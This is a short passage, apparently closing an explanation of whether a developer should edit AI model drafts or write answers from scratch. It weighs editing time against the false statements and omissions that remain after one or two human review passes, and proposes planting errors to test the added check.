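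The developer should therefore drop model A's drafts and hold back model B's until it has added a second check. Writing from scratch took 12 minutes per answer and editing took seven, so editing with a three-minute check would still be two minutes faster.

If the second reader also missed 40 percent of the false statements, 16 percent would remain, which is within the limit. The share could be higher, though, because two readers may well overlook the same error. If the second reader also missed 65 percent of omissions, 42 percent of them would still remain. The second reader should therefore list what the answer needs before reading it. The developer then has to plant a new batch of errors to test whether the extra check works before paying for thousands more edited answers.
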